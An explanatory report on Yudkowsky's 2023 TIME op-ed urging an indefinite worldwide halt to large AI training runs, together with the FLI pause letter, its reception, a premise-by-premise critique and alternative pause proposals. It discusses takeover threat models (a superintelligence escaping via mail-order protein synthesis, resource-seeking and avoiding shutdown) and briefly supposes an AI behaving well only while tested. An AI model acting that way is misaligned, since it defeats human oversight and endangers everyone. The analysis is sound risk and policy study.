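# The 2023 TIME op-ed's argument for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs

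## The open letter, the op-ed and their first reception

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an opinion piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for two decades, argued that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He saw no adequate response except an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He was responding to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a halt of at least six months.

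### What the two texts wanted to stop

Both proposals concern the training stage of building an AI system. A model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March 2023, consists of an enormous collection of numbers that determine what text it produces in reply to any given text. Programmers do not choose these numbers, which start out more or less random. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write fluently and pass exams. This whole computation is called a training run.

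Yudkowsky described trained models as "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", which is close to a literal description. An engineer can print out any number in the array, but in 2023 nobody could explain, for a whole model, what each number contributed to its behaviour.

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of simple arithmetic. AI companies do it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and they wire thousands of these together in a data centre to form a GPU cluster. Yudkowsky described these clusters to TIME's readers as "the large computer farms where the most powerful AIs are refined". Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers regard a run's total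 computation as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system is. People who want to limit what AI can do therefore often propose limits on computation, which an inspector could in principle count.

In this debate, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. A superintelligence is an AI system substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system existed in 2023. Much of Yudkowsky's disagreement with the letter was that it discussed "human-competitive" AI, when he thought the danger would come after AI passed the human level.

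### The letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In its letter, it called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Work on existing systems could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by independent auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm from AI and public funding for safety research.

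The open letter set out the risks as a series of questions. The first two were whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones. The last two went further, to nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace people, and to loss of control over civilisation. The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter. In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March, Akhil (2023) gave the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", which differs greatly from Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a halt.

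The threshold was vaguer than it looked because OpenAI had published little about how it built GPT-4, as the newsletter complained, so an outsider could not easily say what counted as more powerful. The institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, but did not name the amount. It also conceded that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that the racing companies would use the time to coordinate and that the proposal would gather political will. The objection that six months was too short is therefore weaker against the letter than it would be against a plan that claimed to complete the work in that time.

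The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in AI. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. The early list contained false signatures, including one for Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta. Readers in *FLI open letter*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that the institute was deleting false names afterwards instead of checking them first. The institute blamed people who had shared the text on social media before its embargo ended, and said it had since tightened its checks.

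That embargo also explains why sources disagree about the letter's date. The letter is dated 22 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* repeated that date, but Yudkowsky wrote on 29 March that it had appeared "today". The evidence suggests that it was made public on 29 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum at 04:04 that day. Kahn's (2023) first-day report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, went up on *Fortune*'s website at 6:34 that morning, New York time. A day later, Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote that the letter had come out "yesterday" and by then had more than 1,200 signatures. The institute probably put the date 22 March on the text it circulated to prospective signatories. Its page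 now shows 31,810 signatures.

Among the earliest objectors were four AI experts who, Reuters reported on 31 March, were unhappy that the letter cited their research in support of a demand they had not made. On LessWrong, one reader declined to sign because he doubted that any audit could yet prove a future system safe, and worried about having to explain later why he had endorsed a six-month search for one. Another reader pointed out that the letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so even a supporter of an indefinite halt could sign. The first reader granted the point but still declined because he did not trust governments to handle the matter well.

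### Yudkowsky and his turn to public warning

Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter either. He never attended high school or college, and describes himself as a decision theorist. He started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under its original name of Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, where he published hundreds of articles on the dangers of AI. A profile in TIME (2023) describes him as one of the founders of the field of alignment. For most of his career he aimed to find out how to build a powerful AI safely.

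By 2022 he had given up on succeeding in time. On 1 April he announced that MIRI was changing its mission to "Death With Dignity", and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. Despite the April Fools' Day date, TIME reported that the announcement was not a joke. It also reported that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement contributions, because it expects AI to be so disruptive, for better or worse, that ordinary retirement planning is moot.

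If nobody could make such systems safe, the remaining option was to persuade people not to build them. Yudkowsky started in February 2023 by appearing on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In the clip that opens the episode's *Full Transcript*, he says that GPT-era systems cannot end the world by themselves, but that some of the money going into the field will probably "end up actually accomplishing something". He later told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". The hosts took him seriously, and he decided to keep making his case in public. He published the op-ed the next month, then appeared on more podcasts, including one with the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw, and gave a TED talk.

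In the 2023 profile, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99%. A *New York Times* reporter recalled in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that Yudkowsky had said 99.5% at their first meeting. Neither figure comes with a calculation, and the op-ed contains no percentage. It seems safer to take these figures, and the 100% implied by the 2022 announcement, as expressions of near certainty than to read anything into the differences between them.

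Yudkowsky wrote in the op-ed that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed the letter. But he thought they understated the danger and asked for too little to meet it. He would have backed a plan that needed only six months, but he knew of none. Part of his explanation was personal. His partner had written to him on 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out, that she had seen the model's results on standardised tests on the same day that a child, Nina, lost a tooth, and that it was all going too fast. Yudkowsky argued that when insiders talk like this, the time for "playing political chess" over a six-month moratorium has passed. He therefore set out the policy he thought survival required, including a willingness to enforce it by airstrike, though he expected that governments would not adopt it.

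### Laughter at the White House, argument on LessWrong

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing within a day. Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. He then told her that an expert from MIRI was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She answered that a "comprehensive process" was in place, referred to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the administration had issued the previous October, and ended by thanking him for the drama.

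Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* both place Doocy's question to Jean-Pierre at Friday's briefing. The transcript of their exchange is dated Thursday 30 March, and in it Jean-Pierre refers to the letter "that was released yesterday", so Thursday is right.

It is less clear what Jean-Pierre was answering. Doocy quoted six words from the op-ed and added his own condition, that everyone will die unless AI development stops. Yudkowsky had made the narrower prediction that everyone would die if someone built a superhumanly smart AI. Jean-Pierre replied that the White House had "seen the letter", meaning the Future of Life Institute's. Asher then described her as having seen a letter from MIRI, which had not written one. Doocy also asked whether President Biden worried that AI could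 become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. The briefing gave the op-ed a national audience, but the administration did not address its claim.

People closer to the subject were divided. In the LessWrong thread on the op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, one commenter was glad that Yudkowsky had made an extremely large request and said exactly how large it was, but still planned to sign the institute's letter too, to help build momentum. Another was annoyed on behalf of other alignment researchers because he expected the article to make their work harder.

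The sharpest exchange was about the probability of ruin. A sceptic put it at about 1% and thought the proposals "deranged" at such odds, but allowed that everyone would support them at 50% or more. The reply was that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research. That arithmetic supports spending a great deal on safety, but whether it supports a worldwide halt also depends on the harm a halt would do. The sceptic listed many harms, including a delay of years or even decades in extending human life.

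Another commenter objected to the op-ed's tone of certainty. He wrote that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support "everyone will die" without stating some doubt, and that the story of the lost tooth did not represent "the insider conversation", since it came from the partner of one insider with extreme views. Another parent in the thread replied that he had felt the same about his own daughter for two years. He guessed that most people building advanced AI, weighted by their contribution, gave extinction a probability above 5%. If he was right, the passage gave readers a more accurate sense of the field's worry, even though it misled them about the field's certainty.

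Outside those circles, the more common doubt was about politics. In *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a BusinessWorld columnist agreed with Yudkowsky that a six-month pause would achieve little if the danger was as great as Yudkowsky believed. But the columnist thought a complete freeze was about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

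On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody laughed when a reporter raised the subject at the White House that week.

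## The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky never set his op-ed out as a formal argument. His reasons in TIME are scattered between a boast by the head of Microsoft and an email about a lost tooth. Put in order, they come to seven premises:

1. If anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies.
2. Surviving such an AI would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights.
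3. The first critical try allows no correction, because a failure leaves nobody to learn from it.
4. No developer has a plan that would work.
5. Making superhuman AI safe could take at least half of the sixty-odd years that AI took to reach the level of 2023, so thirty years or more.
6. AI capabilities are running far ahead of alignment.
7. No developer can prevent the outcome by stopping alone.

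He concluded from these premises that governments should halt large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, make no exceptions, and enforce the halt. Most of the argument depends on premise 1, for which the article contains little support.

### Why everyone would die

Premise 1 is a conditional prediction. Yudkowsky claimed that people would not survive creating something smarter than humans "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". He did not rule out survival under other circumstances, and he called death the most likely result, not a certain one. In the last lines of the article, he dropped that qualification and wrote that everyone will die. His argument does not need the stronger claim, since probable extinction would already be a reason to stop.

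He supported the prediction by arguing that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, so a superhuman AI will probably not care about them. It need not hate them, but it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. In a conflict, he argued, it would win as easily as the chess program Stockfish 15 beats a ten-year-old. It could also get out of its computers, because some laboratories will produce proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them.

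Most of this is assertion. The chess comparison illustrates how one-sided a conflict would be, but gives no reason to expect one. Yudkowsky needed to show that an AI which companies train to be useful would probably end up with aims incompatible with human survival. He wrote only that nobody knows how to give it better aims, but not knowing how to guarantee better aims does not by itself make them unlikely.

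Yudkowsky made the fuller case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI. It starts from the claim that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, so nobody chooses what a system will end up pursuing. Training favours systems that pursue goals, because doing so helps them succeed at many tasks. But developers cannot specify those goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals that emerge are extremely unlikely to match human values. A superintelligence with other goals would still have a use for the energy and matter that people need to live, and people would lose a contest over them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to Stockfish without being able to name the winning move. They propose the same remedy as in 2023, calling in the book's online supplement, under *Resources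 for Chapter 13*, for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time".

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had tried to make the reasoning explicit in May 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version with premises and a conclusion. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he considered AI systems that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can. He argued that without a breakthrough in alignment, such systems will not value human survival, and that systems that don't will want to kill everyone if they can. He based the second claim on instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off.

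Bensinger saw that this was not quite enough, because an AI could seek resources and still leave people alone. His argument depends on the stronger claim that, for most goals, killing everyone is worth doing whenever there is an easy and reliable way to do it. Someone who doubts premise 1 could reasonably question this claim first, since an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them. The question would then be how likely training is to produce that much care by accident.

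He also warned that people who expect ruin do so because of many separate pieces of evidence, which no neat deduction captures. But his premise that such systems would very likely arrive before any breakthrough in alignment *or in global coordination* helps explain the op-ed. It makes the prediction of ruin partly a prediction about politics, and a worldwide shutdown would make that prediction false. Yudkowsky could therefore expect everyone to die and still see a point in writing the article.

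### Why the work would take decades

In premise 2, Yudkowsky allowed that people could in principle survive superhuman AI, but he thought they would need new science and probably a kind of AI that does not consist of billions of unreadable numbers. That would rule out the method every leading company uses to build its models, however carefully it is applied. He and Soares still hold this view. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement, they hope for researchers who could build a superintelligence instead of growing one. On this view, the world needs several decades to find a different way of making AI, a much larger job than fixing the faults in existing models.

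Premise 3 is that engineers cannot learn from failure with superhuman AI as they usually do. When a bridge collapses, investigators find the cause and the next bridge is better, but if the first failure of a superhuman AI kills everyone, nobody can do this. The premise follows from premise 1 plus the assumption that experience with weaker AI systems does not tell engineers enough about how a stronger one will behave. Critics dispute this assumption. If they are right, a series of harmless failures in weaker systems would give researchers the practice that Yudkowsky thought they would lack.

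The article slightly overstates premise 4. Yudkowsky wrote that there was no plan, but also that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do its alignment research, so OpenAI did have a plan, which he thought was terrible. (He wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all, and did not mention Anthropic.) The reason for his contempt is clearer in the supplement, where he and Soares argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that those researchers could not check its answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's policy staff, is a little less dismissive. It allows that automated alignment research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but still calls it an irresponsible gamble.

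The thirty years in premise 5 is the op-ed's only estimate of how long the work would take. Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and wrote that solving safety "could very reasonably take at least half that long". He gave no reason for choosing half. How long one problem took does not determine how long a different one will take, and calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2023 than in 1963. A large, well-funded alignment programme might finish sooner, but if the problem needs discoveries that each depend on the one before, extra people might not speed it up much.

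The estimate is also for a very low standard of safety. Yudkowsky meant only an AI that does not kill literally everyone, so a higher standard would presumably take longer to meet.

Elsewhere in the article he wrote that people had needed to take the problem seriously "starting 30 years ago". He did not connect this with his estimate, but the two are consistent, since a thirty-year effort begun in 1993 would have been finishing as GPT-4 came out. The estimate seems much more useful as a measure of how late he thought the world was than as a forecast of when alignment would be ready.

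Scher and colleagues also expect a halt to last for decades, but they have a better reason. They argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt in case they need one. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, or it might not be enough. If the problem turned out to be easier than they fear, world leaders could end the halt early. This reasoning does not depend on any comparison with the history of AI, and it would still hold if thirty years turned out to be far too high.

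Premise 6 supplies the urgency, since the need for thirty years of work would be no reason to stop if superintelligence were a century away. Yudkowsky gave no date for superintelligence and thought nobody could calculate one. He thought a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He relied instead on the difference in pace between the two kinds of progress, with capabilities "vastly, vastly" ahead of alignment.

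### Why nobody can stop alone

According to Yudkowsky, many AI researchers believed they were heading for catastrophe but kept working because others would continue even if they quit. He called this a collective action problem and asked the rest of humanity to step in and solve it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* why individual restraint achieves so little. A company that is ahead can slow down and use its lead for safety work, but it gains only as much time as it was ahead by. A company that drops out of the race leaves the danger to whoever remains. The same is true of countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did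 nothing about anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years, which is still far short of thirty.

Whether a country races can depend on whether its rivals do, as Carlsmith shows with a simple example. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If your rival is racing, you have a good reason to race too. But if your rival is holding back, racing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and victory would have to be worth an enormous amount to justify that. In such a situation, each side does best by holding back, provided it expects the other to do the same.

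That helps explain why Yudkowsky wrote in the op-ed that if the policy starts in the United States, China needs to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage. In Carlsmith's example, this belief would be enough to change what it is rational for China to do. Carlsmith acknowledges that it would not sway a government that thinks the danger is imaginary. Such a government would race whatever its rivals did, and would not want an agreement.

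### From the premises to the demand

The halt has to be worldwide because of premises 1 and 7. If a superhuman AI kills everyone no matter where it is built, a country gains no safety by stopping while another continues. Under premise 7, the others will continue.

Yudkowsky refused exceptions for governments and militaries because, according to premise 4, they do not know how to build a safe superintelligence either, and good intentions and tight secrecy would not change that. He and Soares apply the same reasoning even to a single international laboratory working while everyone else stops. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares this laboratory to an international team of alchemists, who still could not turn lead into gold. The comparison is fair if premise 4 is true, but it would fail if the real obstacle were haste and not ignorance, because a laboratory without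 competitors could take as long as it liked.

The demand has also broadened since 2023 because Yudkowsky and Soares are uncertain where the danger begins. The op-ed targeted large training runs and the GPU clusters that carry them out. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they argue that because nobody knows the critical thresholds, preventing superintelligence for decades essentially means stopping AI research and development entirely.

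The plan needs enforcement because the halt must be worldwide and some state is likely to refuse to join. In an addendum of 31 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that his plan would not be viable if every country had to sign voluntarily. He and Soares similarly argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that even if most nations understood the danger, some might be reckless enough to go ahead. A halt that depended on every country's consent would end once one such nation had the chips it needed.

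The halt is indefinite because, according to premises 2, 5 and 6, the world lacks the science it would need, could take decades to develop it, and will reach superintelligence first if nothing changes.

"Indefinite" here means without a fixed end date, not permanent. A halt with one would expire whether or not anyone had solved alignment, and nobody can predict when alignment will be solved well enough to choose the date. It therefore makes more sense to end the halt when some condition is met. The op-ed implies that the halt should end when people are ready, but gives no test for readiness. Scher and colleagues suggest several criteria: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence when the time comes.

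Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the halt must end. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer "No", because researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways of making AI or some rogue actor would get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would also require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities, and they would consider it a poor choice even if it didn't. They want the halt to last long enough for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent humans, who might solve alignment on the first try. Yudkowsky and Soares want these people to be clear-sighted enough never to predict that an engineering project will finish on time and under budget unless it actually will.

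The problem with an indefinite halt is that it still has a deadline, and nobody knows when it is. Its supporters believe the halt will break down sooner or later, so the conditions for ending it have to be met before then.

### The exception for biology

Yudkowsky wrote that with unlimited freedom to write laws, he might make one exception, for AI systems trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. These systems could not be trained on text from the internet, or to the point where they started talking or planning. He said he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated matters at all.

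Yudkowsky could make an exception for biology because premise 1 is about systems that plan and pursue goals across many subjects. An AI that only predicts the shapes of proteins is not a competitor to humanity. The safety of his proposal depends on limiting what the system learns and can do, not on its subject, so the exception is consistent with his argument even though his own example of how an AI could escape from its computers involves laboratories making proteins to order.

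The exception would also make the ban harder to enforce. Besides measuring how much computation a training run uses, an inspector would have to find out what the system is for, what data went into it and whether it has begun to plan. Anyone who wanted to break the rules could claim to be doing biology. Yudkowsky did not spell out this complication, though it is the obvious one. He was willing to give up the medical benefits of the exception to keep the rule simple.

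By 2025 Yudkowsky had become more willing to allow exceptions. He and Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which an international agency could authorise training for safe purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exception would need two-thirds of the votes on the agency's fifteen-member executive council, and could cover training runs larger than the treaty's normal limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would examine each project to catch disguised ones, which would be more work for the agency than enforcing the op-ed's rule. The exceptions could have benefits beyond medicine, since Yudkowsky and Soares think that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up the work on human intelligence.

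### How long a halt would have to last

Simple arithmetic shows how the thirty-year estimate affects the length of the halt. The model is this report's own illustration and takes only the thirty-year figure from Yudkowsky.

Suppose alignment needs A years of work at its normal pace, and superintelligence is C years away. Without a halt, alignment gets C years of work and is ready in time only if C is at least A. Now suppose that governments stop all progress towards superintelligence for H years, while alignment continues at a fraction r of its normal pace. The halt adds the equivalent of rH years of work. It is long enough if

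C + rH ≥ A

If A = 30 and C = 10, alignment is 20 years short. If alignment work continues at full speed during the halt (r = 1), the halt must last 20 years. If it continues at half speed (r = 0.5), the halt must last 40. If it stops completely (r = 0), no halt is long enough. A halt could also speed up alignment work, for example if AI researchers who could no longer build larger models moved into safety. At double speed (r = 2), the halt would need to last only 10 years.

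Unless a six-month halt speeds up alignment work, it adds at most six months of that work. It would then turn failure into success only if alignment would otherwise have been less than six months late. Nobody knows whether it would be, which is why even Yudkowsky thought six months was better than nothing. Suppose someone thinks alignment could be anywhere from ten years early to thirty years late, with every point in between equally likely. If alignment work continued at full speed during the halt, they should expect a six-month halt to turn failure into success in about 1% of cases and a twenty-year halt to do so in 50%.

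The formula assumes that superintelligence is still C years away when the halt ends, which favors the case for a halt. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that capabilities could jump almost overnight once developers are free to use all the computing power they have. Better algorithms would have a similar effect. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year.

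Suppose, then, that progress towards superintelligence continues during the halt at a fraction s of its normal pace. The halt now has to satisfy

C + (r − s)H ≥ A

and superintelligence must not arrive before it ends. With alignment at half speed and s = 0.1, the halt must last 50 years instead of 40. With s = 0.2, no halt is long enough. Superintelligence would arrive in the fiftieth year, by which time alignment would have had the equivalent of only 25 years of work. So a fairly small leak can defeat a very long halt.

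Yudkowsky's proposal partly addressed this by having governments lower the limit on computation over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit much of the research that produces those algorithms. This would keep s low, but it could easily also lower r, because the same experiments often serve both purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this overlap in research on how language models work. They expect that a partial understanding would let people build much more efficient AI long before a full understanding let them align it. Carlsmith objects more generally that the most extreme kinds of shutdown can fail to allow for the alignment research they are meant to provide time for.

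Whether the shutdown would work depends heavily on what kind of research alignment needs. If alignment research requires experiments on the most powerful models, shutting down every large GPU cluster would nearly stop it. If it mainly needs theory, or smarter people, it could continue without the clusters. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the latter, which makes their support for a total shutdown more consistent than it first appears. Someone who thinks alignment advances mostly through work on frontier models could accept all seven premises and still conclude that the shutdown would fail.

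### What the premises leave out

If all seven premises are true, they give good grounds to expect that continuing on the present course will probably kill everyone and that a short delay will not prevent it. To conclude that there should be a worldwide shutdown, Yudkowsky also needed at least three assumptions that he did not defend.

One premise is that alignment work would remain productive during the halt. If it did not, a halt could only postpone extinction. The delay would still be worth a lot to the people who got to live for another few decades, and a supporter might reasonably settle for it. But supporters would then have reason to keep the halt going for as long as possible, with no prospect of ending it safely.

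He also assumed that the halt would hold. Scher and colleagues point out that a country outside the agreement could build superintelligence, or a country inside it could do so in secret. Leaders might then have to choose between trusting a failing agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. A halt that binds only cautious developers could be worse than no halt, because it would let reckless ones finish first. Yudkowsky said he did not expect governments to adopt his policy. That does not refute him, since a policy can be the only one that would work even if governments are unlikely to adopt it. But his argument does require that the halt would work if they did.

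The third assumption is that the halt would do less harm than it prevents. In the addendum of 30 March, Yudkowsky accepted that treaties have downsides and that enforcing one can mean war or sanctions that starve families. He invited critics to argue that his treaty was not worth it. He did not make the comparison himself, and he hardly needed to, given how certain he was that everyone would otherwise die. Almost any harm that leaves some people alive is smaller than that. Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks: the loss of useful AI, a risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, and damage to industry and financial markets. Carlsmith worries most about the concentration of power that international enforcement could bring, and about giving ground to authoritarian governments.

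The argument also has a gap, because Premise 4 addresses AI developers' plans but not what governments might do short of a shutdown, such as licensing training runs or preparing to stop later. Yudkowsky thought such measures inadequate, but he does not argue against them individually in the article.

### If the risk is only 10%

In his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the probability of human extinction from AI at around 95–99%. Few other people who worry about AI go that high. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, but they don't ask readers to accept such a high figure. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that this is enough to justify the agreement they propose. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction,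 if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, so not everyone accepts even 10%.

Much of the argument survives at 10%. A failure would still be irreversible, and it would still kill people in countries that had no part in building the AI. The reasons for a worldwide agreement also remain, and may even grow if several developers each take a separate risk. Five independent attempts at 10% each would carry a combined risk of about 41%. (Real attempts would probably have causes of failure in common, which would make the combined figure lower.)

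A lower estimate of the risk of extinction makes it much harder to weigh a shutdown's benefits against its harms. Suppose a shutdown would halve the risk. At Yudkowsky's estimate of 99%, it would remove nearly 50 percentage points, and few side effects could outweigh that. At 10%, it would remove only five, so a one-in-twenty chance that the shutdown itself led to a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be a serious objection rather than a minor one. Carlsmith accepts that considerations like this could outweigh the case for a particular form of restraint even while a significant risk from AI remains. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war depends even more heavily on his high estimate.

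The argument for refusing exceptions is also weaker if the risk is 10%. With that average, a careful international project might carry a 2% risk and a careless company a 30% risk. It would then matter who builds superintelligence, which Yudkowsky denied, and an international project could be better than waiting several more decades.

To support a halt at 10%, Scher and colleagues point out that societies take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, citing the nuclear industry as an example. But governments mostly make nuclear power safe by refusing to license a plant until its operator has shown that it is safe, and they have not banned plants worldwide. The comparison therefore supports a licensing rule more directly than it supports a shutdown. Carlsmith favours such a rule, under which a developer could not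 legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear safety standards.

In practice, a shutdown and a licensing rule might not differ much. If Yudkowsky was right that no developer has a workable plan, no honest inspector could issue the certificate. A licensing rule that every country enforced would then halt the most dangerous training runs until a developer had one. At a 10% risk, the case for stopping depends more on whether any developer can show that its AI would not kill everyone than on whether superhuman AI probably would.

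## The case for a shorter or conditional pause

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 or 20% has reason to want a halt, but also to worry about the harm a very long one would do. In 2023, for example, Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at more than 50%. Readers objected, with some justification, that his evidence for the decline was thin. He thought that short, carefully designed pauses could reduce the risk from AI a lot without adding much to the other risk.

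### The options in 2023

Alexander was summarizing a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had hosted. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant. Besides the option of carrying on as before, Alexander found four proposals: a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause and a total stop.

The open letter proposed a simple pause, in which everyone stops for six months or some other fixed time. Many participants had signed the letter, but none would defend this version. Most thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause would stop very little. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, and the companies least concerned about safety would be the most likely to ignore the pause.

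A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up regulation to replace it. David Manheim, one of the participants, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small systems quickly and test frontier models for dangerous abilities, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander thought that regulators usually prevent the harms they are supposed to prevent, but also block many useful things. Someone worried about extinction might accept that loss, though it is a discouraging prospect for someone whose main worry is spam.

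Such an agency can only be as effective as its tests. An AI that knew it was being tested might behave well until its release, and a sufficiently capable one might be dangerous even while confined to the regulator's computers. Alexander recognized that people who expect either will want a total stop, which was Yudkowsky's position. One participant became convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions like these and very little was about values.

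### Saving the halt for the last moment

The surgical pause differs from the simple one in timing and length. Its supporters would delay the halt until just before someone builds a dangerous system, because alignment researchers can learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. In the formula C + rH ≥ A, waiting raises r, the pace of alignment work during the halt. If researchers worked three times as fast with nearly dangerous models to study, a one-year halt would equal three years of ordinary work.

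The length of the pause depends on how far ahead the leader is. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the right pause is 1.9999 years, the longest the West can take without losing its lead. The leader can do this alone, without a treaty. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised to do this when the time came, though he did not find the promises equally believable.

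One reader objected that if the system could kill everyone, the pause should last as long as it takes to make the system safe, because nobody benefits from being on the side that builds it first. Whether this is right depends on how much the leader can reduce the risk before the rival catches up. Suppose two years of extra work would cut the leader's risk from 40% to 15%, while the rival would go ahead at 40%. If the leader paused for longer than its lead, the rival would build the system first, at the higher risk. But if the leader could only reduce the risk to 90%, compared with the rival's 95%, the lead would hardly matter, and it would be much more useful to stop the rival too.

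Alexander conceded that nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how far ahead the leader is. Supporters of the surgical pause recommend being very conservative about both, which means pausing early in case dangerous AI is close and briefly in case the lead is small. Taken far enough, this advice leads to a short pause starting now, which is what the surgical pause was meant to improve on. Alexander admitted that the proposal was less a worked-out plan than a plea to be strategic.

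Stopping too late is also a much worse mistake than stopping too early. A company that stops too early wastes some of its lead on weaker models, while one that stops too late may already have built the system it was worried about. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory could do so without noticing.

Alexander was willing to try a regulatory or surgical pause, strong if other countries joined and weaker if they didn't. According to Zvi's critical 2026 reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but opposes asking companies and countries to stop unilaterally, because this would damage the world's chances if the global pause never happened.

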